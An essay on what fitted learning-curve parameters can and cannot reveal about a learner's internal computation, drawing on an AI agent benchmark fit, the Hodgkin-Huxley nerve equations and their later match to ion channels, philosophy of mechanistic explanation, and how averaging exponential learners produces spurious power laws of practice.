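# What parameters fitted to learning curves can say about internal computation

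## What a fitted parameter might describe

A learning curve plots performance against experience. The experience can be practice trials, training data, examples in a prompt or hours of work, and the learner can be a person, an animal, a factory or a neural network. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time cumulative output doubled. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that engineers now use much the same curve to plan the training of large language models.

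Researchers usually fit a formula to a learning curve, and the formula has parameters, such as a ceiling or a rate. A summary reading treats a parameter as only a description or forecast of the observed behaviour, while an internal reading takes it to correspond to a quantity that the learner holds or uses in its computation. The two readings are easy to confuse because both can start from the same curve and the same fitted value.

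A recent case has both. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gave AI agents (language models that run programs and submit work repeatedly) 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. The agents worked for twelve hours on each task while the test system recorded their best score so far. Averaged over the tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, then 45.7, 48.1, 49.8, 50.9 and, at twelve hours, 51.3. To averages of this kind the paper fits the formula

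S(t) = C / (1 + (h/t)^β)

where S is the score after t hours, C is the ceiling, h is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve climbs. Fitting the formula to the six scores above gives C ≈ 54.9, h ≈ 0.81 hours and β ≈ 1.0.

The 0.81 hours probably don't describe any single run. On individual tasks, the agents' performance stayed flat for long periods, jumped and sometimes fell, and only the average is smooth. *EdgeBench* calls the three numbers "empirical descriptors" of the aggregate curve. A few pages later, however, it makes a claim about a process when it interprets β as the speed at which the solved parts of a task open up the unsolved ones.

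### Fitting, and what a good fit is worth

A curve family is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Examples include power laws, exponentials and S-shaped sigmoids. A fit picks one curve from the family by setting the parameters. Least-squares fitting chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. If the errors follow a bell curve with known standard deviations, the two methods agree once each gap is divided by the standard deviation of its error.

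Researchers often choose the family of curves out of habit. Mohr and van Rijn's *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) observes that most of the families in use are ad hoc and have no theoretical motivation.

The usual measure of success is R², which equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the data from their own mean. For the six Opus scores the fit above has an R² of about 0.999. That sounds decisive. But the curve 56.6 − 28.2·t^(−0.68), from a different family, also has an R² of about 0.999 on the same six points. It puts the ceiling at 56.6 instead of 54.9, and reaches half of it after about an hour instead of 49 minutes. Both of those times fall before the first of the six scores, so they come from the formula at least as much as from the data. (The rival also implies negative scores for the first twenty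 minutes or so, which nobody would defend, but six points that start at two hours cannot expose it.)

R² is poor at distinguishing between formulas here because most learning curves rise quickly and then flatten, and any formula that does the same will account for nearly all of the spread. In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) generated data from a three-parameter curve that is the *EdgeBench* formula under another name. They added random noise to make 2,000 data sets at each of six noise levels, then fitted nine S-shaped formulas to each data set. Even at the highest noise level, the average R², adjusted for the number of parameters, stayed above 0.99 for all nine formulas, including the wrong ones. Choosing the formula with the highest adjusted R² identified the true one in only 35 to 48 per cent of data sets at the three noise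 levels for which they list results. Choosing by the Akaike information criterion, which balances likelihood against the number of free parameters, identified it in more than 80 per cent at low and medium noise and in about half at high noise.

*EdgeBench* compared its formula with four alternatives on its full recordings of up to 72 hours. Its formula had a typical error of 0.390 points. Three other S-shaped formulas had errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404, and a straight line in the logarithm of time had 0.717. These results are good grounds for rejecting the straight line, but they give little reason to prefer one S-shaped formula over another.

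In psychology, Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit alone should not raise anyone's confidence in a theory with free parameters. They say readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory.

Extrapolation is a harder test because the researcher fits one part of the curve and predicts another. Viering and Loog recommend holding back part of the data to do this, since a formula can overfit a learning curve just as a model can overfit its training set. *EdgeBench* fitted the first 6.5 of 12 hours and forecast the rest with a typical error below one point for all five models it tested. Such forecasts are useful for deciding how long to let an agent run. However, Opus gained only about three points in the forecast period,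 so the test was fairly easy. A formula can also forecast well under either reading of its parameters.

### Five things a number can be about

Suppose that the fit is good and the forecasts hold. The parameter may then describe any of the following.

- The observed curve alone. A parabola passes exactly through any three weekly measurements of a typist's speed, and its coefficient on t² is a fact about those three points.
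- The way the researcher measured or averaged. Someone throws a die again and again and writes down the highest result so far. The expected record climbs from 3.5 after one throw to about 4.5 after two and 5.0 after three, though the thrower learns nothing.
- The distribution of tasks that the learner met. In a model from Novikov, a learner meets one of K equally common situations at each step and masters it at once. The share it has mastered after t steps is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^t, close to an exponential with rate 1/K. Move the same learner from a world of 100 situations to a world of 50 and the rate doubles.
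- A functional variable in the learner, such as a degree of belief. A program starts with a belief of 0.1 that a coin has two heads (otherwise it is fair) and revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Its forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 0.55 to 0.89 after five heads in a row, and a fit to the forecasts returns the 0.1 that the program stores.
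- A physical part or a circuit. The output of a device rises as a capacitor charges through a resistor, and the fitted time constant equals the resistance times the capacitance. In a neural network the counterpart would be a circuit, meaning a subset of the components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given computation.

Later sections refer back to this list. Only its last two items support reading a parameter as a description of the learner's internal computation. The examples of the die and the world of 50 situations show that a number can be real, stable and informative while describing something else.

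Some parameters don't fit neatly under any one of these items. An effective parameter summarizes the combined effect of many hidden details, as viscosity does for a fluid. Viscosity is a property of the fluid, not of any single molecule, and it can be used to predict how the fluid will flow in a new pipe. A learning rate fitted to a network could be similar. If so, a search for a single component that stores it would fail, but that failure wouldn't show that the learning rate was meaningless.

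### When the data cannot fix the number

Fitting the capacitor's voltage curve also doesn't determine the resistance and capacitance separately. A one-megohm resistor and a one-microfarad capacitor give a time constant of one second, and so do a 100-kilohm resistor and a 10-microfarad capacitor. The voltage curve is the same in both cases.

The simplest example of the problem is y = a·b·t. If the data show a line with slope 6, a and b could be 2 and 3, 6 and 1, or any other pair with that product, so only the product ab can be recovered. Neither a nor b is structurally identifiable, meaning that even perfect, unlimited data of this kind would not determine either value. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) shows the same problem for exponential decay at a rate p·q, where four different pairs with the product 6 produce the same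 curve.

A different measurement can sometimes resolve this ambiguity, though denser sampling of the same output cannot. In one of Alsammani's examples, a drug moves between two compartments of the body, and a researcher who samples only the outer one can recover two of the rates but cannot tell which is which. The researcher can tell them apart by sampling the central compartment instead, or by running a second experiment with an inhibitor that changes only one of the two rates. Similarly, a researcher studying a learner could record something inside it, or intervene on one component and see which parameter shifts.

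Practical identifiability requires that the finite, noisy data at hand fix a parameter's value within useful limits. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having a confidence interval of finite size. The paper recommends checking this with the profile likelihood, which shows how much worse the fit becomes when one parameter is held at a chosen value and all the others are refitted. For the six Opus scores, holding β at 0.9 gives a best-fitting ceiling of 55.9 and a half-way time of 0.78 hours, while holding it at 1.1 gives 54.0 and 0.85 hours. R² stays above 0.998 in both cases. Six points therefore leave all three parameters somewhat uncertain, although the denser recordings behind them would leave less uncertainty.

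A model can forecast accurately even when its parameters are poorly constrained. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give the example of the function 1 + 1/θ. When θ is large, the output barely depends on it, falling only from 1.02 to 1.01 as θ doubles from 50 to 100. Someone who wants only the output therefore doesn't need to know θ precisely, at least until conditions change, since a parameter that hardly matters under the conditions used for fitting can become critical under others. But the accurate output reveals very little about θ itself, which is a problem if θ is supposed to be a fact about the system and the aim is to learn its value.

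Both kinds of identifiability also assume that the formula is correct. With enough throws, a statistician could estimate a parameter of the die-thrower's curve to many decimal places, even though there is no learning for it to describe. Identifiability is necessary for interpreting a parameter as a description of internal computation, but it is far from sufficient.

### Which inside?

The word "internal" is ambiguous. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what hardware implements them.

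The coin program can be explained at each of Marr's three levels. At the first, its forecasts are the correct ones for someone who starts with a belief of 0.1. At the second, the program keeps that belief in memory and revises it after each toss. At the third, certain transistors hold the number. A table that lists the forecast for each possible run of heads, with 0.55 in the first row and 0.89 in the sixth, would behave identically, and a fit would still return 0.1. The first-level explanation would still hold, because the table acts as if it had started from that belief. But the table doesn't store or revise a belief, so an internal reading at the second level would be false.

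An internal reading of a fitted parameter can mean that the learner's procedure uses the quantity, or that an identifiable piece of hardware carries it. The second claim is stronger and usually requires the first. For neural networks, the relevant hardware is normally the network's own units and connections, not the chip they run on. Establishing a mechanism takes much more than finding a number that matches, because one has to say what the parts are, what each does and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

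### Two positions

Some researchers think the parameters of a well-derived law can reveal something about a model's internal computation. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, which studies how a language model improves at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They derive their curve from the assumption that the model updates by Bayes' rule, so each parameter has a meaning before fitting, for instance as the model's prior belief in a task. They write that such parameters "mean something" and can help explain how a model works without a full examination of its internals. They add that non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well, and that they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

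Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and cannot reveal the structure of the learner, because three quite different mechanisms produce power-law curves that nobody could tell apart in practice. Novikov therefore calls it "methodologically incorrect" to infer internal structure from the curve without additional information. Arora and colleagues suggest that future work could look inside the models to find out how they carry out Bayesian updating, if they do.

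## Fitted exponents in the nerve-impulse equations

Researchers in nerve physiology fitted curves decades before they identified the parts that produce them, so we can now compare the fitted numbers with those parts. The curves show how easily ions cross a nerve fibre's membrane in the milliseconds after a change in voltage. Although they aren't learning curves, their fitted numbers raise the same problem of interpretation, which philosophers of science still debate.

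A nerve cell signals by firing an action potential, a brief jump in the voltage across its membrane that travels along the fibre. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) described it mathematically in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*. They worked on the giant fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to hold an electrode inside. Their main instrument was the voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there.

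The current had an inward phase followed by an outward one. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, describes how Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium and potassium currents. They replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which cannot cross the membrane. The inward phase vanished, and they took the remaining current to be potassium current. They subtracted this from the total to get the sodium current. They then divided each current by its driving force (the gap between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which that ion has no net flow) to get a conductance, and fitted the conductances.

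### Choosing the exponents

When the inside of the fibre suddenly became less negative, the potassium conductance stayed low for a moment, then climbed and levelled off. When the voltage returned to rest, the conductance fell at once, with no such delay. A simple exponential fitted the later part of the rise but not its slow start. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore wrote

g_K = ḡ_K · n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

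where ḡ_K is the maximum conductance, n runs from 0 to 1, and α and β are rates that depend only on voltage. If n climbs from 0 towards 1 with time constant τ, the conductance follows (1 − e^(−t/τ))⁴, which is almost flat at first. If n falls from 1 towards 0, the conductance follows e^(−4t/τ), which drops immediately. One formula thus covers both the slow start and the prompt fall.

They also offered a physical picture in which potassium can cross at a given site only when four similar charged particles are all in the right position, and n is the chance that any one of them is. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains the asymmetry by noting that all the particles must move before ions can pass, while a single particle moving back is enough to stop them.

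Sodium conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays put, so it needed a second variable:

g_Na = ḡ_Na · m³ · h

Here m rises quickly and h declines more slowly, and each follows an equation like the one for n. In the physical picture, three activating particles must be in place and a fourth, blocking particle must be out of the way. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that a single variable with a more complicated equation might have worked, but they chose two variables because they were simpler to apply.

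One of Hodgkin and Huxley's measurements shows how much the fitted values depend on the chosen maximum conductance and exponent. After a voltage step of 38 millivolts, the potassium conductance levelled off at 10.29 millimhos per square centimetre. This was 42 per cent of the maximum, which they had set at 24.31 on assumptions they described as "somewhat arbitrary". Their final value of n was the fourth root of 0.42, or 0.81. A time constant of 2.6 milliseconds fitted the rise, which gives α = 0.31 and β = 0.075 per millisecond when combined with that value of n. With a sixth power, the same conductance would have given n = 0.87 and different rates.

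The recorded conductance started even more slowly than the fourth power allows. Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't consider the improvement worth the additional complication. Neighbouring exponents are hard to tell apart because a change in the time constant makes up for most of the difference. With an exponent of 1, the conductance reaches a tenth of its final value in 15 per cent of the time it takes to reach half. With exponents of 4, 5 and 6, the figures are 45, 49 and 52 per cent. The recordings could therefore easily rule out an exponent of 1, but they gave no strong reason to choose 4 over a higher power.

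The full equation adds up the currents:

I = C · dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴(V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + ḡ_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the last is a small leak of other ions. After fitting everything to voltage-clamp records, Hodgkin and Huxley calculated how the voltage would change with the clamp released. Without further adjustment, the equation gave roughly the right shape, size and speed for the action potential and the right recovery period after it. It also reproduced anode break, in which a fibre fires after the experimenter switches off a current that was holding it more negative than at rest. Predicting these results was a much harder test than fitting the clamp records. However, the calculated peak was too pointed, because the potassium conductance began to rise too early, and too much potassium crossed the membrane with each impulse.

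Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They wrote that equations of a very different form could no doubt have fitted the data equally well, and would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour just as well. They did consider it established that voltage-driven changes in permeability were enough to explain the impulse. They therefore took the two conductances to describe real properties of the membrane, but did not make that claim for the exponents.

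### The parts in the membrane

For the next two decades, even the existence of separate channels was in doubt. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille, who recalled that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

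Charged particles that move inside a membrane should produce a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current and found no sign of it, which meant that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. According to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (2023), physiologists reported the first recordings of it in 1973, from calcium channels in muscle and from the sodium channels of the squid fibre. The recordings showed that something charged did move, but the current alone didn't show how many pieces it consisted of.

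Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. Each channel switched abruptly and at random between open and closed. The sum of several hundred of these recordings looked like the smooth current of a whole cell.

Later structural work showed that a potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, and that all four change shape as the channel opens. This matches the 4 in n⁴. The rest of the picture was less accurate. Levy points out that the subunits don't travel from one side of the membrane to the other, as the imagined particles did. The channel is a water-filled pore that twists open.

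Even the exponent of 4 does not match the channel exactly. Four subunits that each moved once and independently would produce the fourth-power curve, but the squid recordings start more slowly than that, so at least one of those assumptions is probably false. Some subunits may move in more than one step, or the movement of one may affect the others. A last step that all four take together would also add delay. If Hodgkin and Huxley had insisted on the best fit, they would have published an exponent of 5 or 6, which would not have corresponded to anything in the channel.

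The sodium channel is a single protein with four similar domains, each with a voltage sensor, but the exponent on m is 3. The blocking particle does not represent the fourth domain, because the part that plugs the pore is not one of the four. Levy describes such a part as a ball on a chain that swings into the mouth of the channel. That is quite close to the blocking particle of 1952, so h has a better physical counterpart than the 3 does. The formula m³h also assumes that the plug moves independently of the activating particles. Hodgkin and Huxley had considered the alternative, in which the activating particles themselves change after they move and so end the current, but they set it aside for convenience, not because the data excluded it.

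In a separate calculation, they estimated that about six electronic charges must move to make sodium conductance grow 2.7-fold for every 4 millivolts. One particle could carry all six charges, or six particles could carry one each. Three particles with two charges each would be consistent with m³, but none of their measurements favoured that arrangement.

### Whether the equations explain the impulse

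Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. On this view, an explanation has to describe the real parts, their activities and their organisation. Such an explanation is useful because it answers more questions about what would happen if someone changed the system. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops nerves from firing. A modeller can reproduce this by setting ḡ_Na to zero, but has to know that the poison blocks sodium channels to understand why zero is the right value.

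Craver also cites the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who wrote that look-up tables could have replaced the formulas for conductance. Hodgkin and Huxley did something close to this when they computed action potentials. They read α and β from tables with an entry for every millivolt, so the formulas for those rates were dispensable. The variables n, m and h would have been harder, if not impossible, to replace, because the conductance at any moment depends on the recent history of the voltage, and some quantity in the calculation has to represent that history.

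Craver concedes in a footnote that parts of the equations turned out to correspond to features of the channels, but calls the match imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That seems about right for the exact value of 4, which was chosen partly for simplicity. It seems too strong for the exponent being larger than 1, because the delay was real, several parts do have to move before the channel opens, and an exponent above 1 was a sign of a process with more than one step.

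Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turn the idea into a general requirement. In their view, a neuroscience model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables should correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among them to causal relations.

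The nerve equations partly meet this requirement. The maximum conductances correspond to the available channels, n⁴ to the share of potassium channels that are open, and the 4, loosely, to the subunits. The 3 and the constants in the formula for β, 0.125·e^(V/80), have no clear counterparts. Hodgkin and Huxley chose that formula because it was the simplest that fitted reasonably well. The requirement also implies that the equations gained explanatory force between 1952 and the discovery of the channels, although the equations did not change. Kaplan and Craver can accept this odd implication because they ask for a plausible mapping, and plausibility depends on the available evidence.

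Levy thinks the equations explained from the start how the behaviour of a whole fibre arises from a great many small gates, each either open or shut, that act independently of one another. On this view, the molecules were left out deliberately to show this. There was evidence for such gates in 1952. An earlier theory, in which carrier molecules took sodium across the membrane, predicted a large outward current before the inward one, but none appeared. Warming the fibre made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as expected if heat speeds up the gates without adding to their number.

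The history of research on the channels supports Levy here. Single-channel recordings confirmed the picture of separate gates without any knowledge of the protein's structure. But they confirmed only that channels are independent of one another, not that the subunits within a channel are. Levy accepts this limit and says that the form of the fitted expressions was no basis for inferring the structure of the gate.

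Others defend the equations on different grounds. Pence (*Potential Controversies*, 2017) argues that they are causal and in an important sense explanatory, and that Craver and others have misread the inventors' caution. Schaffner (*Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, 2008) treats them as a prototype that biologists extend to other organisms by analogy. The extension has worked well. Levy cites Connor and Stevens, who in 1971 described gastropod (snail and slug) neurons by adding a second potassium current to equations of the same general form. This success supports the overall scheme of voltage-controlled conductances much more than it supports any particular exponent.

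Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, also defends the view that a model can explain without referring to parts at all, by breaking a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities of the same system. A child's ability to divide, for example, might consist of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. Separate evidence that the child has those abilities would make this analysis more than a guess. Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that the psychological models Weiskopf relies on are unfinished descriptions of mechanisms.

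The nerve equations seem to do rather well by Weiskopf's own standard, although he follows Craver in classing them as mere description. The fibre's ability to fire consists of abilities to raise its sodium conductance, shut it off again and raise its potassium conductance, and the choline experiment gave separate evidence that the sodium and potassium currents are distinct. The same standard counts against the particles, because the best evidence for them in 1952 was the fit itself.

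### Viscosity and irrelevant detail

Viscosity, the earlier example of an effective parameter, measures how strongly a fluid resists its neighbouring layers sliding past each other, so a single molecule has no viscosity. The drag per unit area equals the viscosity times the rate at which speed changes across the layers. An engineer can measure an oil's viscosity by timing a steel ball as it sinks through the oil, then use the same value for that oil in a pipe.

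In simple cases physicists can derive the viscosity from the molecules. For a dilute gas it is roughly ⅓ρvλ, where ρ is the density, v the average speed of the molecules and λ the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. If the density halves at a fixed temperature, λ doubles and the viscosity stays the same. So the molecules produce the viscosity, but nobody can use it to calculate how many molecules there are.

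The quantity n⁴ describes a population of channels rather than any single channel. After the 38-millivolt step it was 0.42, so if the maximum corresponds to every channel being open, about 42 in every hundred were open and the rest were shut. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted n⁴ under the voltage clamp and then used it to predict how an unclamped fibre would fire. This kind of predictive success does not support the further claim that the exponent counts particles.

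Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, go further in defending models that leave things out. They argue that some models get their explanatory power from an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, not from features the models share with the real system. On this account, the systems behave alike because the details that distinguish them make no difference at that scale. In a lattice gas, for example, particles hop along a grid and collide by a few artificial rules, yet their average motion follows the equations of a real fluid. This view is hard to reconcile with a second claim by Kaplan and Craver, that a model explains better as it includes more of the relevant detail. *Dynamical Models and Explanation* reports that claim in order to dispute it.

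For the nerve, this defence would require showing that the details of gating make no difference to the impulse. Nobody showed this in 1952, and the calculations suggest that it is only partly true. If an exponent is somewhat too low, the fibre can still fire, but the impulse has too sharp a peak. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that the minimal-model account risks becoming just an appeal to features that the systems have in common. Nerve cells do seem to be such a case, since squid and gastropod neurons share a set of voltage-dependent conductances, which are exactly what the model represents. Minimal models also don't help someone who wants to read the exponents as structure, because the impulse carries no information about details that make no difference to it.

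### What the conductance curve could not supply

Better recordings of conductance would not have settled how many parts a channel has. A channel with one moving part that must pass through four steps in a row to open can open and close with exactly the same time course as a channel with four independent subunits. This happens if the forward rates of the steps are 4α, 3α, 2α and α and the backward rates are β, 2β, 3β and 4β, because the number of subunits in position rises and falls at those same rates. Both channels give an exponent of 4, and if every step moves the same amount of charge, their gating currents are also identical.

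Researchers therefore had to determine the number of subunits from the protein itself. A physiologist can test whether the subunits move independently by altering one and leaving the other three unchanged. If they do, only the altered subunit's rates should change. In the sodium channel, the discovery of four sensors does not establish which of them must move before the channel conducts or what brings the plug into the pore. Interpreting the exponent 3 structurally requires evidence about the individual domains.

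## Human practice curves and the effect of averaging

Psychologists who study practice have usually had little besides the practice curve, whereas physiologists could eventually compare the exponent in n⁴ with the parts of a channel. For about twenty years, many of these psychologists treated the curve's exponent as a clue to how people acquire skill.

A practice curve shows how the time a person needs for a task falls with the number of times the person has done it. In 1926 the psychologist Snoddy studied people tracing a maze that they saw only in a mirror. The logarithm of performance, plotted against the logarithm of the trial number, gave something close to a straight line. A line of this kind is the mark of a power law, which psychologists usually write as

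T = A + B·N^(−c)

where T is the time on trial N, A is the time that would remain after unlimited practice, B is how much practice can save after the first trial, and c is the exponent. (The logarithmic plot is exactly straight only if A is zero.) Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the case for a general "power law of practice" in a chapter of Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). They hoped that such a regular pattern would reveal something about the basic mechanisms that turn knowledge into action. As Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, recount, the chapter examined 15 experiments, averaged each over its participants, and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential every time.

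The exponential, T = A + B·e^(−rN), differs from the power law in its relative learning rate, which is the improvement per trial divided by the improvement still possible. For the exponential this rate is always r, but for the power law it is c/N, which falls with practice. Suppose r is 0.05 and c is 0.5. At trial 10 both learners are removing 5 per cent of their remaining excess time per trial. At trial 100 the exponential learner is still removing 5 per cent, but the power-law learner is removing only 0.5 per cent. The exponential learner halves the excess about every 14 trials, while the power-law learner has to quadruple the number of trials to halve it, from 10 to 40 and then to 160. If individual people follow the power law, a theory of skill has to identify what makes their relative learning rate fall.

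### Chunks and races

Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people learn by chunking. A chunk is a pattern built from smaller patterns the person already knows, as when a reader takes in a whole word instead of its letters. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) assumes that people process a chunk faster than its separate parts, that they acquire chunks at a constant average rate, and that large patterns recur less often than small ones.

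They applied the theory to a task devised by the psychologist Seibel, in which a person sees ten lights and presses the buttons that match the ones that are on. There are 1,023 possible arrangements, excluding the one with every light off. If the arrangements come up equally often, a given light is on in about half the trials and a given pair in about a quarter, but a particular arrangement of all ten appears only once in 1,023 trials. A chunk for two lights is therefore useful again within a few trials, while a chunk for all ten is rarely useful again. The learner keeps storing chunks at the same rate, but later chunks save less time on average.

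Rosenbloom and Newell wrote a program that worked this way and ran it on nine trials with five lights. Longer runs required too much computation, so they estimated the rest with a simpler model in which each trial took 13 processing cycles plus 31 for each pattern used. A trial took 168 cycles when handled as five patterns and 44 when handled as one. Over 72,633 simulated trials the times followed a power law, as Seibel's human data did over more than 75,000 trials. To get this result, they had to slow the model down by letting it store a chunk at only one opportunity in a hundred, because it would otherwise have mastered every arrangement within three or four passes through the set.

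Even if the chunking theory is right, the learner does not hold the exponent anywhere. The learner holds chunks, and the exponent comes from the rate of storing them combined with how often the patterns recur. The same person would probably show a different exponent in a task with more repetitive patterns. (Heavy-tailed task distributions, in which a few tasks are common and a great many are rare, can produce power laws without any chunks.)

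A different mechanism predicts the same law. Logan (1992), in *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, assumes that each encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory, and that these memories race to supply the answer. The fastest retrieval tends to be quicker when there are more memories, so responses speed up with practice. If retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution (a family that includes skewed distributions like those of human response times) with shape parameter k, the average time of the fastest retrieval among N memories falls as N^(−1/k). With k = 2, halving the time takes four times as many memories.

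This theory is easier to test than most because it ties the exponent of the practice curve to the spread of response times. A researcher can estimate k from that spread and compare its reciprocal with the exponent. Logan's predictions mostly held in 12 data sets. Logan points out that most other theories of skill leave the exponent free, and that their supporters could just as well have built them to produce some other curve.

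### How exponentials average to a power law

All of these theories try to explain why the relative learning rate falls. But the relative rate of an average can fall even if no individual's does. Suppose two people start with the same number of errors, and their errors decline exponentially at constant rates of 1 per hour and 0.1 per hour. At the start, their average error declines at a relative rate of 0.55 per hour. After five hours, the faster learner has almost no errors left to remove, so the average declines at a relative rate of only 0.11 per hour.

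William Estes warned in 1956 that any average curve could come from countless different sets of individual curves. But he didn't want researchers to give up averages. A theory of individual learning, together with an assumption about how individuals differ, implies a shape for the average curve, which researchers can test.

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, carried out this calculation for exponential learners. Suppose a person with learning rate r still makes a share e^(−rt) of the original errors after practice time t. Suppose also that r varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, with shape a and rate b:

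f(r) = b^a · r^(a−1) · e^(−br) / Γ(a)

The mean of r is a/b, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the group's average error M(t), weight each person's error by f(r) and add up over all values of r:

M(t) = ∫ e^(−rt) · f(r) dr = (b^a / Γ(a)) · ∫ r^(a−1) · e^(−(b+t)r) dr

The two exponentials have combined into one. What remains under the integral is a gamma distribution without its constant, with b + t in place of b, so the integral equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a. The Γ(a) cancels, which leaves

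M(t) = (b/(b + t))^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

This is a power law (shifted so that it starts at 1), and no individual in the group follows it. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the average error is 0.71 at t = 1, 0.30 at t = 10 and 0.10 at t = 100. A person who learns at the group's mean rate of 0.5 would have errors of 0.61, 0.007 and practically zero at the same times. The long tail of the average comes from the slowest learners. At t = 100, the 16 per cent of the group with rates below 0.02 make about 96 per cent of the remaining errors.

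The exponent a measures how similar the learners' rates are, and is not the learning rate of any one learner. The standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean is 1/√a, so a more uniform group has a larger exponent. In the first section's list of things a parameter can describe, the exponent belongs under the way the researcher averaged.

Murre and Chessa also show that only a gamma distribution gives exactly this curve. If every individual's curve is exponential, a perfect average curve would therefore determine the distribution of rates. Real data would rarely do so, because very different distributions can give similar average curves. Rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum also give an average that approaches a power law, and so do rates that follow the right half of a bell curve. When the distributions are scaled to agree in the long run, the average error at t = 10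 is 0.100 for the even spread, 0.098 for the half bell curve and 0.091 for a gamma distribution with a = 1. By t = 100 they differ by about 1 per cent, and small measurement errors would hide the difference.

The effect can appear even in small groups. In Murre and Chessa's simulations, once a group had more than a few exponential learners, a power law usually fitted their average curve better than an exponential did. *Spurious Power Laws of Learning and Forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2009) describes earlier simulations in which the spurious power law had an R² above 0.985 for groups of realistic size. Longer practice made the power law less likely to fit better than the exponential. Averaging can also change the shape of other curves. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (Murre, 2023) shows that averaging power functions tends to produce a log power function.

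Studying one person at a time only partly solves the problem. A student's vocabulary score averages over words, so if the student learns each word exponentially but some much faster than others, the student's curve can look like a power law. *Human learning*, by Karl Newell (not Allen Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu, considers how exponential processes on several time scales could add up to a power law. If those processes run inside the learner, the slowdown is a real property of that learner. The resulting curve could be identical to a group average, so we cannot tell from the curve alone whether the mixture is in the person, the word list or the group.

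### Fits to individual learners

In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested the power law on individual learners in *The power law repealed*. They gathered 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the results towards the power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that the exponential fitted better in more than 80 per cent of individual cases. Its own data, on the sense of balance, show the same bias. The power function's typical error was 31 per cent larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 measurements.

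Evans and colleagues, who include all three of the survey's researchers, later saw two ways in which it might have been unfair to the power law. The exponential might have won because it is more flexible, even with the same number of parameters. And if people improve slowly at first, the power law suffers more, because it drops most steeply at the start. They therefore added a delay to both formulas. The delayed exponential is

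T = A + B·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

When τ = 0, the function is the ordinary exponential. When τ is larger, the relative learning rate starts at r/(τ + 1) and rises towards r with practice. For example, if r is 0.05 and τ is 9, the rate starts at 0.005 and reaches half its final value after about 44 trials. The power law instead implies that the relative learning rate falls with practice.

They fitted the curves to 17 of the earlier data sets, keeping people and test items separate, and compared them using a criterion that estimates how well each curve would predict new data. An exponential form scored best in 15 of the data sets, and in 11 of those it was the delayed version. The delayed power law scored best in the other two, both from mental arithmetic, though one of those results was very tentative, and the ordinary power law scored best in none.

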